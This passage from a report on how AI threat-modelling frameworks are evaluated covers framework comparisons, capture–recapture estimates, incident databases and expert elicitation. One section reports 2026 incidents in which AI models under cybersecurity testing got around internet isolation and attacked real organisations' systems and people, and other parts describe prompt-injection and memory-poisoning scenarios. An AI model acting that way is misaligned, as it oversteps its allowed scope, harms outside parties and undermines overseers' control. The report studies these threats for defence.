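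STRIDE-GPT did best on threats in which an action is attributed to the wrong party, recovering eight of nine, as might be expected since spoofing is STRIDE's first category. It did worst on failures of accountability, recovering three of seven, even though repudiation is also a STRIDE category. It recovered six of ten in the group closest to the leaflet attack, where the payment no longer reflects what the customer wanted. These numbers are small, but they don't support a simple division in which STRIDE handles old threats and misses the ones that come with AI.

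All 124 threats from STRIDE-GPT matched at least one entry in the catalogue. Some entries are very broad, however, which weakens this support for the catalogue. One covers hostile text that reaches an agent through product listings, messages from other agents, retrieved documents or tool results, and almost any threat about misleading text would fit it. The two methods also used the same definitions of AP2's stages and security properties, which Aviv and colleagues acknowledge may have increased the agreement.

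The researchers checked the language-model judge's verdicts unevenly. They reviewed all 32 positive verdicts and changed one, from full to partial. They did not review the 16 negative verdicts this way. Instead, two outside annotators, each with five years' experience in cybersecurity, considered whether each unmatched entry was a valid threat to AP2 and distinct from the matched entries. One annotator accepted all 16. The other accepted 15, and the two agreed to keep the remaining one.

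So the 16 entries are probably not padding. But the annotators worked from the catalogue and AP2's documentation, and they were not asked to search the 124 generated threats for matches the judge had missed. If it missed any, STRIDE-GPT recovered more than 32.

The comparison also does not show that STRIDE was responsible for the 16 omissions. People built, refined and sorted the MAESTRO catalogue into families, while STRIDE-GPT was run only once per deployment and might have recovered more with further runs. A fairer test would run the same model with each framework the same number of times and score the results against a list that came from neither framework.

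### Checklists and self-assessed completeness

Some comparisons use general attributes of the methods instead of a list of threats. In *Threat Modeling: Evaluation and Recommendations*, written for the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) compared 12 methods on attributes such as maturity, ease of learning and quality of documentation. This helps an organisation choose a method, but a well-documented method can still miss many threats. Shevchenko and colleagues wrote that no comprehensive study covered all 12 methods and that they could "only speculate" about effectiveness.

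A "yes" in such a table can overstate the evidence. The tables list the SEI's own hybrid method as giving consistent results, but according to the text, the study of it was inconclusive. Shevchenko and colleagues concluded that no single method covers all potential threats, and recommended combining PASTA with parts of STRIDE and LINDDUN. They did not test this combination, though it sounds sensible.

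A completeness score can be more misleading than a checklist because it looks like a measurement of what one wants to know. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, reports a score of 0.93 out of 1 for a threat model of language-model systems. Karagjaur compiled the threat model's 24 attack variants from 45 sources. The score came from comparing the threat model's seven system assets with the components of a real language model, Mistral Small 3.1. Six of the seven assets were fully represented in Mistral Small 3.1.

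The 0.93 therefore measures how much of Karagjaur's diagram exists in the real system, not how many of the real system's threats the threat model includes. A diagram of the bank's assistant that left out the payment tool could still score a perfect 1, because everything on it would exist.

Karagjaur also tested one of the threats by sending the model prompts designed to get past its safety training. With an extra safety measure, the share of applicable prompts that produced harmful output fell from 78% to 70%. This is good evidence that the threat is real and that the defence was weak, but it doesn't show whether the other threats are real or whether any are missing.

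### Three methods and many teams

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes an earlier SEI experiment in which more than 250 participants, from novices to professionals, tried STRIDE and two alternatives, Security Cards and Persona non Grata. Security Cards is a deck of physical cards that a group uses to brainstorm about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and about the people an attack could affect. In Persona non Grata, a team invents specific attackers and works out what each of them would do. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another and applied it to a second system. The systems were an aircraft maintenance application and a drone, so the results may not carry over to AI assistants.

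The researchers compared the teams' threats with the types of threat that professionals had identified. Because many teams used each method, the researchers could distinguish whether a method can lead people to a threat at all from how likely any one team is to report it. A single trial would confuse the two. Teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but their results differed substantially from team to team. Persona non Grata had a narrower focus and gave the most consistent results. Results from STRIDE teams varied greatly. None of the three methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, and teams using some methods never found certain types.

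The number of teams may explain part of Security Cards' lead, since Mead reports results from 23 teams that used it and only 13 that used STRIDE. Suppose the tally included any threat type that at least one team reported, and each team had a 10% chance of reporting some obscure type with either method. The chance that at least one team would report it is 75% with 13 teams and 91% with 23.

Some methods also yielded many types of threat that weren't on the professionals' list. Mead notes that these could be false positives or just unusual. The unmatched threats on VulnBank were ambiguous in the same way.

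Mead expected a merger of Security Cards and Persona non Grata to give a more consistent and complete view of the threats. The SEI's hybrid method, which also uses elements of STRIDE, followed from this idea, but its test was inconclusive. A simpler option is for the bank to have different teams use different methods, then pool the threats they find. This would produce a longer list, but the bank still wouldn't know how many threats no team had found.

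### Estimating how many threats nobody found

If two teams search the same system for threats separately, they can estimate the total number of threats using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

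Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of threats the two teams find, m the number they both find, and N the unknown total. If the first team's success with a threat makes the second team neither more nor less likely to find it, the second team should find about the same share of the first team's threats as it does of all threats:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team at the bank finds 30 threats and another finds 24, with 18 in common. These figures are enough to estimate the total number of threats and each team's recall without an answer key. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different threats, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. The first team's estimated recall is 75%, because it found 18 of the second's 24 threats, and the second's is 60%, because it found 18 of the first's 30.

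The estimate is rough even if the assumptions hold. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 34 to 45 threats. The teams have already found 36, so between zero and nine could remain.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers match the two lists, and generous matching makes the search look more complete. If they accept only 15 threats as shared, the estimated total is 48, with 9 unseen. If they accept 20, the estimated total is 36, with 2 unseen.

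Shared blind spots are a bigger problem because they cannot be detected from the counts. Suppose the bank really faces 60 threats, and 20 of them involve attacks that neither team has heard of. The teams search the other 40 as before and find 30 and 24, with 18 in common. The formula still gives a total of 40, which implies that 4 threats remain unseen, when there are actually 24.

The estimate can be too low even when every threat is findable, because both teams tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose 30 of the 60 threats are obvious, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other 30 are obscure, and each team has a 10% chance of finding any one of those. On average, each team would find 27 threats, 19.5 of which the other team would also find, and the estimated total would be about 37 instead of 60.

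Two frameworks derived from the same earlier work would have the same effect, since each would lead its users to many of the same threats. The AP2 comparison is an extreme case. STRIDE-GPT found 32 of the 48 threats in the catalogue and no others, so the formula gives an estimate of 48 × 32 / 32 = 48 threats in total, but that isn't enough to conclude that AP2 has no other threats.

The estimate can also be too high. If the bank's software specialists find 30 threats, its AI specialists find 24, and only 2 are shared, the estimated total is 360. The overlap is small because the teams were looking for different things. To evaluate a cross-domain framework, the bank needs either two teams that each cover all the domains or a separate estimate for each domain.

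Software engineers began using capture–recapture in the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remained in a document after several reviewers had inspected it. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Lionel Briand, Khaled El Emam and colleagues checked such estimates against data from real inspections. They found that with too few inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates could be substantially too low. They recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

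There seems to be no published capture–recapture estimate for the threat model of an AI system, but Adamov and colleagues' results on VulnBank allow a rough trial because the number of vulnerabilities in the answer key is known. The estimated total from the two merged ThreMoLIA outputs is 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. Together the outputs covered 58, which would leave at most one vulnerability by this estimate, but the key contained five more. Both outputs came from the same tool and the same language model, so their mistakes were probably related.

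The bank should therefore distrust a low estimate, though a high one may be a useful warning. If two broadly trained teams find 30 and 24 threats and share only 8, the formula gives an estimate of 90. Reviewers should first check for missed matches between threats that are worded differently. If the overlap really is that small, the teams should keep looking for threats.

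## Comparing threat frameworks with recorded incidents

Two teams that have never heard of an attack can't discover it by comparing their lists, but they might read about it in the news. Researchers therefore also compare frameworks with recorded incidents. They choose a database, decide which of its entries to use, try to place each one in a category of the framework, and count the ones that fit:

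Classification coverage = I_classified / I_total

I_total is the number of incidents in the sample, and I_classified is the number that fit at least one category. Researchers use the same method in conventional security. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) mentions a framework for privacy breaches whose developers checked it against 207 incidents.

The rules for including incidents can change coverage considerably. Suppose the bank collects 50 incidents involving other banks' AI assistants and can classify 40 of them, so coverage is 80%. If the other ten are all near misses, excluding near misses would raise coverage to 100%. Both rules are defensible. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't.

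Researchers have to choose whether to classify incidents by cause or by harm. A threat framework needs the cause, since a bank can't tell what to fix from the label "financial loss". But the harm is usually easier to learn from a news story.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database, based on 5,866 submissions from volunteers. Most submissions are news articles that the volunteers happened to read. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports that nearly every entry has a title, a description, a date and the names of those involved. Labels for the type of failure or the attacker's intent are optional, and contributors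 fill them in inconsistently.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases also lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. If a newspaper reported that a bank's assistant had paid a stranger, the story might not reveal which of several threats was responsible. The model could have followed instructions in a leaflet, acted on a false note in its memory, or misunderstood the customer without any attacker being involved.

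The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It uses language models to identify which clusters of news articles describe an incident and which describe a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, but warn that it can split one event into several entries.

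In August 2026, OECD's incident monitor recorded one event in at least three entries, after one of Meta's models broke into another company's system during a test. The entries have AI-written summaries, which differ. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to the company's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the break-in with an unrelated court ruling. Someone who counted entries would get three incidents instead of one, and might put them in different categories.

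ATLAS case studies contain more technical detail, but some describe researchers' demonstrations rather than incidents. MITRE also breaks each case study down into ATLAS techniques, so using the case studies to test ATLAS would be circular. Huwyler (2025) notes in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that the catalogue concentrates on malicious intent and largely leaves out failures without an attacker.

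Vulnerability databases such as CVE describe flaws in software and how to fix them. A record can describe a flaw without showing that anyone exploited it. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, classified 6,639 records, 6,297 from three such databases and 342 from a collection of news reports about AI harms. They call all the records incidents, but on the definitions used here about 95% are vulnerabilities. Databases devoted to AI vulnerabilities are still small. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports in one of them, AVID.

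### Nine domains and 133 incidents

Huwyler, who teaches at a law school in Madrid, designed a taxonomy to help companies estimate what AI risks could cost them. It has nine domains:

1. misuse
2. poisoning
3. privacy
4. adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool or overload a model)
5. biases
6. unreliable outputs
7. drift (a model becoming less accurate as the world changes)
8. supply chain
9. theft of intellectual property

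Each domain contains between five and eight sub-threats, and there are 53 in all. Misuse, for example, includes prompt injection, deepfakes and disinformation.

To validate the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between 30 May and 17 November 2025. All of them fitted one of the taxonomy's nine domains. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%). The remaining nine incidents fell into the other six domains.

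The paper gives conflicting accounts of this sample. The abstract refers to incidents from 2025 and the results section gives the dates above, but the methods section gives a range of 2019 to 2025. The methods section also lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, while in the results misuse is the most common and bias is rare. Perhaps the methods section describes an earlier version of the analysis. Huwyler is the sole author and doesn't mention a second coder, so it is unclear how many of the 81 misuse cases another person would have classified differently.

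The taxonomy and the test also both draw on the AI Incident Database, which Huwyler used, along with OWASP's assessments, to decide which sub-threats to prioritise. The literature search behind the taxonomy ran to November 2025, the month in which the sample ends. Because the taxonomy was built partly from this database, it ought to fit the incidents recorded there.

### Why full coverage is easy to achieve

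A framework with the single category "AI incident" would also classify all 133 incidents, and every incident in any other sample, but it would not help anyone protect a system.

Huwyler's taxonomy is informative, but its 100% coverage of the 133 incidents isn't evidence of that, because the score hardly depends on most of the taxonomy. A version with only three of the nine domains (misuse, unreliable outputs and supply chain) would still cover at least 93% of the incidents (124 of 133), even though it would omit poisoning, privacy and model theft.

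Broad domains also group incidents that need different defences. The misuse domain includes the leaflet attack, because it is a prompt injection, and a phone call in which a fraudster deceives a customer by cloning the bank manager's voice. Asking the customer to confirm each payee would probably stop the leaflet attack, but it would do little about the phone call because the deceived customer would confirm.

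A framework can also appear to cover every incident because the coder never answers "none of these". Lambros and Wilson tested 20 candidate categories for OWASP's language-model list. The classifier behind their main ranking put every record into one of the 20, but when one person reviewed 1,200 records by hand, about 38% belonged in none of them. Coverage of those records was therefore 100% according to the classifier and about 62% according to the hand review. Many of the records that fit no category described real harms, such as biased hiring software, that had nothing to do with a vulnerability in a language model.

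*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in their filings to the US financial regulator. It counts an incident as covered if the company disclosed that type of risk. The paper is more open than most about the effect of this rule, and acknowledges that fewer incidents would count as covered if the filing's text had to match the incident.

### What zero misses in 133 can show

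Suppose that Huwyler's domains are specific enough and that every classification was right. The sample would still leave room for some incidents that fit nowhere. If a share p of incidents fit no domain, and the incidents are independent of one another, the chance of finding no misfits among 133 is (1 − p)¹³³. Setting that chance at 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/133) ≈ 0.022

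Up to about 2.2% of incidents could fit no domain. This bound applies only to incidents like those sampled, which were added to one database during less than six months of 2025. Suppose only one incident in ten gets recorded, and a tenth of the unrecorded ones fit no domain. Then 9% of all incidents would fit no domain, and the sample might not contain any of them. The bound also gives every incident equal weight, although one that fits no domain could do more damage than the other 132 combined.

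### Which incidents reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it has to survive, that record has to reach someone who reports it, the report has to be picked up for the database, and it has to fit the database's definition. Differences in pass rates multiply across the filters. If deepfake scams passed each filter 80% of the time, about 26% of them would reach the database. If attacks through poisoned documents passed each filter 40% of the time, only about 0.4% would. Even if the two were equally common, the database would contain 64 deepfake scams for every poisoned-document attack.

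Some breaches go unnoticed by the organisations they affect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the breach. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first review had missed.

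Press attention affects which incidents are recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that journalists favour surprising or controversial cases, that nearly all the media reports in the AI Incident Database are in English, and that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while failures that become routine may no longer make the news. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that problems that arise while a company is designing or developing a system are probably underreported too, partly because companies have little reason to publicise them. It suggests that confidential repositories, such as one MITRE is developing, may make the data more representative.

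Huwyler also attributes the low counts for bias and drift to underreporting, since companies often don't disclose these failures. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to accept Huwyler's conclusion that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice, because the 61% figure for misuse may partly reflect which incidents newspapers prefer to cover.

### Incident counts and experts' rankings

Lambros and Wilson, who both lead the OWASP project whose list they tested, ranked the 20 categories by frequency in their records, after correcting the counts for the classifier's estimated error rates. They then compared this ranking with one by about 29 practitioners. The two rankings agreed only weakly. Their weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises small differences in rank less than large ones, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the agreement could be due to chance.

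| Category | Rank by experts | Rank by records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning of an agent's persistent memory | 4 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

The experts could still be right despite these differences. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies already defend against prompt injection, that attacks on agents' memory are too new to have left many records, and that misinformation is a broad category that includes many deepfakes. The bank would be unwise to stop worrying about false notes in its assistant's memory just because few other companies have reported any. For threats with so few records, experts' estimates may be the best evidence available.

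Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking "robust" because relabelling the records with four other language models did not produce a better ranking. But relabelling tests only the ranking by records, since the experts' votes did not depend on which model labelled the records.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list reportedly gives the votes three-quarters of the weight and the incident records one quarter. Its reported publication date is August 2026, although the 2025 edition still appeared to be current in November. OWASP may have good reason to use the records this way, but records that helped determine the list can't also serve as an independent test of it.

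Researchers can also use incidents to look for specific omissions in a framework. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) gathered 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They report several that ATLAS lacked, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and leakage of training data that a model has memorised. A list of missing threats is more useful to MITRE than a coverage score, because MITRE can check each threat and add it to ATLAS. But most of the 93 threats came from papers, so the study depends more on threats that researchers have thought of than on recorded incidents.

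### Whether two coders would agree

Two coders could both report 100% coverage while disagreeing about the category of every incident in a sample. A coverage score therefore needs a separate measure of agreement between coders, which few of these studies provide.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) is an exception. Two coders independently labelled 150 of its 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI system had failed, which is closer to what a threat framework has to classify.

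*Agents of Chaos* (2026) measured agreement on attacks described in the research literature, which usually contains more technical detail than news stories. One coder identified 280 attacks on AI agents and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks were on both lists. Of these shared attacks, 159 had complete labels, and the coders put 79% of them in the same main class (kappa 0.75). That is good agreement, but it covers only about 125 attacks, or 34% of those that at least one coder identified. The coders agreed least about where in the system a safeguard should apply (41%, kappa 0.37), which matters a great deal to anyone choosing a defence.

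In Lambros and Wilson's study, one person made the final decision on all 1,200 hand-labelled records and overruled the language models' consensus on 553 of them. The models could often have been wrong, or the categories could be ambiguous. Lambros and Wilson think ambiguity explains most of the disagreement. They also applied their method to 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had labelled, and reproduced only 26% of the labels.

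*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes some erratic answers, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Freezing a framework and waiting

A harder test would use incidents that nobody knew about when the framework came out. Researchers would pick a dated version of the framework, write down their rules for including incidents, and then collect every incident that came to light afterwards and met those rules. Coders who had not helped write the framework would look for an entry that described each incident and record "none" if they found no match.

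An entry would count only if it was specific enough to suggest a defence. It would have to identify the source of the threat, the part of the system it affects and how it causes harm. For example, "Text in a retrieved document makes the model call a payment tool" would count because developers could respond by confirming the payee or limiting what retrieved text can trigger, while "AI misuse" would be too vague. The one-category framework would score zero on this measure, although it scores 100% on classification coverage.

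A long catalogue has more chances to match, so the fairest comparison would be with a rival of similar length. The researchers would also have to wait for enough incidents to occur. To show with 95% confidence that a framework covers at least 90% of later incidents, they would need it to cover 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

No published study seems to test an AI threat framework this way. Lambros and Wilson fixed their categories, records and statistical model before seeing any results, which is good practice, but the events behind the records had already happened. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) sets out five classes of vulnerability and matches them to incidents from summer 2026. Siddik drew up the classes after those incidents and rightly calls the match illustrative rather than independent validation.

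### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

Those incidents allow a rough version of the test, since several frameworks were published before them. AI developers measure how well their models can attack computer systems by having them try to break into simulated targets. In 2026, some of the models went on to attack real targets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed".

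In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left it open. Irregular was also the partner in Meta's incident and told reporters that the problem was the same, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed agents internet access during testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI says two of the 19 actions involved its model, and AISI attributes the other 17 to one of Anthropic's models.

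No outside attacker had taken control of the models in any of these cases. People had asked the models to attack something, but not these targets. The table shows to what extent earlier frameworks had identified this kind of threat.

| Framework version | Closest entry | Defence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2, March 2025 | None, because it covers only attacks | None |
| ATLAS, as Huwyler described it in 2025 | Largely outside its scope | None |
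| Huwyler's taxonomy, November 2025 | None of the 53 sub-threats, though a coder could choose a broad domain | None specific to this threat |
| OWASP's language-model list, 2025 edition | Excessive agency | Remove powers that the task doesn't need |
| OWASP's agent list, in use by March 2026 | Rogue agents | Monitor agents and be ready to stop them |

OWASP's two lists match the recorded incidents best. "Rogue agents" is the right kind of category because the agent itself is the threat. In the example from March 2026, an agent deletes backups to save money, with no outside attacker. "Excessive agency" describes a condition more than a behaviour, but it suggests a concrete defence. AISI has since decided that staff must justify giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default, which is the sort of restriction the entry calls for.

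Neither entry singles out the test environment as a place where the threat might arise. Siddik compared earlier surveys of agent security and found that they mostly catalogue attacks on agents. None of them treated a deliberately capable agent, the environment used to test it and the response to an incident as parts of one security problem.

Huwyler's taxonomy shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. A coder could file these incidents under misuse or unreliable outputs and keep coverage at 100%, even though no sub-threat describes an agent that takes harmful actions unprompted. Or the incidents might be excluded from the sample, because Huwyler included only production systems and these models were being tested.

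The classification also depends on when the coder does the work. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, attributes the incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A coder relying on that entry would blame the test environments, but after reading Anthropic's later account would also blame the models.

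The comparison also depends on whose threat model is being tested. The companies whose systems the models entered faced an intrusion from outside, which STRIDE and other conventional frameworks already cover. Anthropic says that the models used basic techniques in its first three incidents. A company could have defended itself against those techniques without considering that the intruder might be an AI model.

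These cases can't be used to score the frameworks. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents share a testing partner and a cause, so they aren't independent. AISI's could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Anyone who already knows what happened can easily read the events into a phrase like "rogue agents". In a fair test, coders would classify these incidents mixed in with many others, without knowing which ones had prompted the study.

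Developers may name a threat in advance and still not prepare for it. Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier reports on its models, but it didn't anticipate these incidents in its pre-release tests. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the setting was real and no solution within the exercise's intended limits.

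## Eliciting and weighing expert judgement

There are few records of attacks on AI agents' memory, so a bank has to rely on expert judgement to estimate how likely one is. It might ask a panel of specialists to name the threats to its assistant, judge whether the resulting list is complete, and estimate how likely and how costly each threat is.

The bank should combine the specialists' answers differently for listing and for estimating. If one specialist in ten mentions the insurer's leaflets, the leaflets belong on the list, even though a majority vote would exclude them. If one in ten puts the yearly chance of a wrong payment at 90% and the rest say about 5%, the bank should check that everyone understood the question the same way, and can then average the estimates.

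Judging completeness is the hardest task, because an expert who has never heard of an attack can't notice that it is missing. An expert's confidence is also a poor guide, as it was for the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study. The bank will learn more by asking experts for the probability of something it can later observe, such as a red team finding an unlisted route to an unauthorised payment. Comparing their answers with the results of several exercises would show which experts' confidence is reliable.

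### From Delphi to IDEA

The best-known procedure for collecting estimates is the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. The organisers send every expert the same briefing and questions.
2. Each expert answers alone, giving probabilities and written reasons.
3. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the estimates, the points of disagreement and the reasons behind outlying answers.
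4. The experts revise their estimates, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers converge.

Three rounds of elicitation typically take three to four months. For a 1990 study of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years, an effort few banks would make to assess a chat assistant.

Convergence is also weak evidence that an answer is right, since experts may change their minds because they are outnumbered. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi study that doesn't ask experts to agree. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The organisers then mathematically combine the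 experts' estimates, which may still differ.

Suppose the bank asks five experts how likely it is that a hidden instruction will cause at least one unauthorised payment next year. Each expert first studies the system alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the truth lies within the range. The best guesses are 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%, an average of 13.4%. The group then discusses the estimates and learns that the expert who said 40% was counting payments that the bank would stop in time. They agree to count only money that leaves the bank. The experts answer again in private, giving 5%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 12%, which the organisers average to 8%.

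### How OWASP ranked its lists

OWASP relies on experts to propose and rank the entries on its lists. It compiled the 2025 language-model list through brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. OWASP (2026) released the 2026 edition on 3 August, which has replaced the 2025 list as the current one.

For the new edition, the project leaders checked the vote against incident records for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, confirms that the vote kept three-quarters of the weight. According to ReversingLabs, another vendor, the leaders did this because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the practitioners' collective judgement.

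The choice of weights strongly affects the scores. A simple weighted average of Lambros and Wilson's two rankings, which may not be OWASP's formula, gives prompt injection 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 and misinformation 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25. Equal weights would give 6.5 and 7.5, nearly a tie. In the published list, prompt injection is first and misinformation seventh.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, like Lambros and Wilson, attributes the low count of prompt injections to companies' defences. That may well be true, but the same argument could justify keeping any threat that experts already rank highly near the top, since they could take few incidents as evidence that defences work and many as evidence that the danger is real. Comparing attack rates on systems with and without the usual defences would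 be a fairer test.

OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the list. Far fewer may have ranked the entries, since Lambros and Wilson's expert ranking came from only about 29 people. Such a vote helps a bank decide which threats to deal with first, but it leaves out any threat that nobody nominated.

OWASP (2025) released its list for agents in December 2025 after more than a year's work with over 100 contributors, and describes it as peer-reviewed. Reviewers can spot an implausible or badly explained entry much more easily than a missing one.

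### Cooke's classical model

OWASP's leaders chose the three-to-one weighting themselves. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), bases each expert's weight on a test.

The organisers ask the experts questions whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers do, or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three values that, in their judgement, the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert's uncertainty is well judged, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

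Analysts measure the gap between the observed and expected shares with this formula:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the observed share of true answers in band i, and pᵢ is the expected share. Analysts multiply I by 2N, where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance. Analysts estimate this probability using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation when there are few questions.

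Suppose three experts each answer ten questions:

| Expert | True answers in the four bands | 2 × N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Carl | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Ana's observed shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, so I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.0444, and 2 × 10 × 0.0444 ≈ 0.89. Her score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because matching the expected shares exactly would require fractional numbers of answers in each band. Carl's shares are 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. He is badly overconfident, because his ranges should have contained nine of the ten true answers but contained only two.

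An expert could also get a good score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. If Ana and Carl gave equally narrow ranges and there were no cut-off, Ana's weight would be about 160,000 times Carl's. Ten questions are much worse at detecting moderate overconfidence. For example, Ben would pass a cut-off of 0.05 even though his ranges contained only six true answers.

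Weighting experts by performance doesn't always change the estimate much. Lorenz and Fritz reproduced an earlier study in which 22 specialists used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the performance-weighted and equal-weighted medians were about the same.

Good test questions draw on similar knowledge to the real ones, but few exist for new AI threats. Few attacks have a known success rate, and specialists may have read about those that do. Results for older models may not apply to newer ones. Attackers also rarely publish their failures (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*), so nobody can work out how often they succeed.

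The bank could write some questions itself. For example, it could hide an instruction in a leaflet, ask the experts how many times in 100 runs a test copy of the assistant will make a payment after reading it, and then run the test. The results would show which experts understand the model's behaviour, but would be much weaker evidence of who can predict how many criminals will try the attack.

Ana's score also doesn't show whether the bank's list of threats is complete. She could give excellent estimates for all 30 threats on it and never have thought of the leaflets. More test questions wouldn't help, because calibration only measures her estimates on the questions she is asked.

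### Turning estimates into losses

ThreatFinderAI, the tool that people without security training used to analyse a medical platform, can also turn experts' estimates into a range of possible losses. Von der Assen and colleagues tried this with a Swiss legal advice company that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters.

For each risk, the user enters a lowest and highest loss per event, a lowest and highest number of events, and a confidence level for each range. From these ranges, the software models the losses with a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very large ones, and the number of events with a Poisson distribution. It then draws from both 100,000 times and reports the losses that the company has an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of exceeding.

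The largest risk was losing customers after a leak of personal data. The estimate was up to five such events in ten years, each costing between 100,000 and 500,000 Swiss francs, with 90% confidence. From this, the tool calculated an expected loss of 1.82 million francs and a pessimistic loss of 2.67 million francs.

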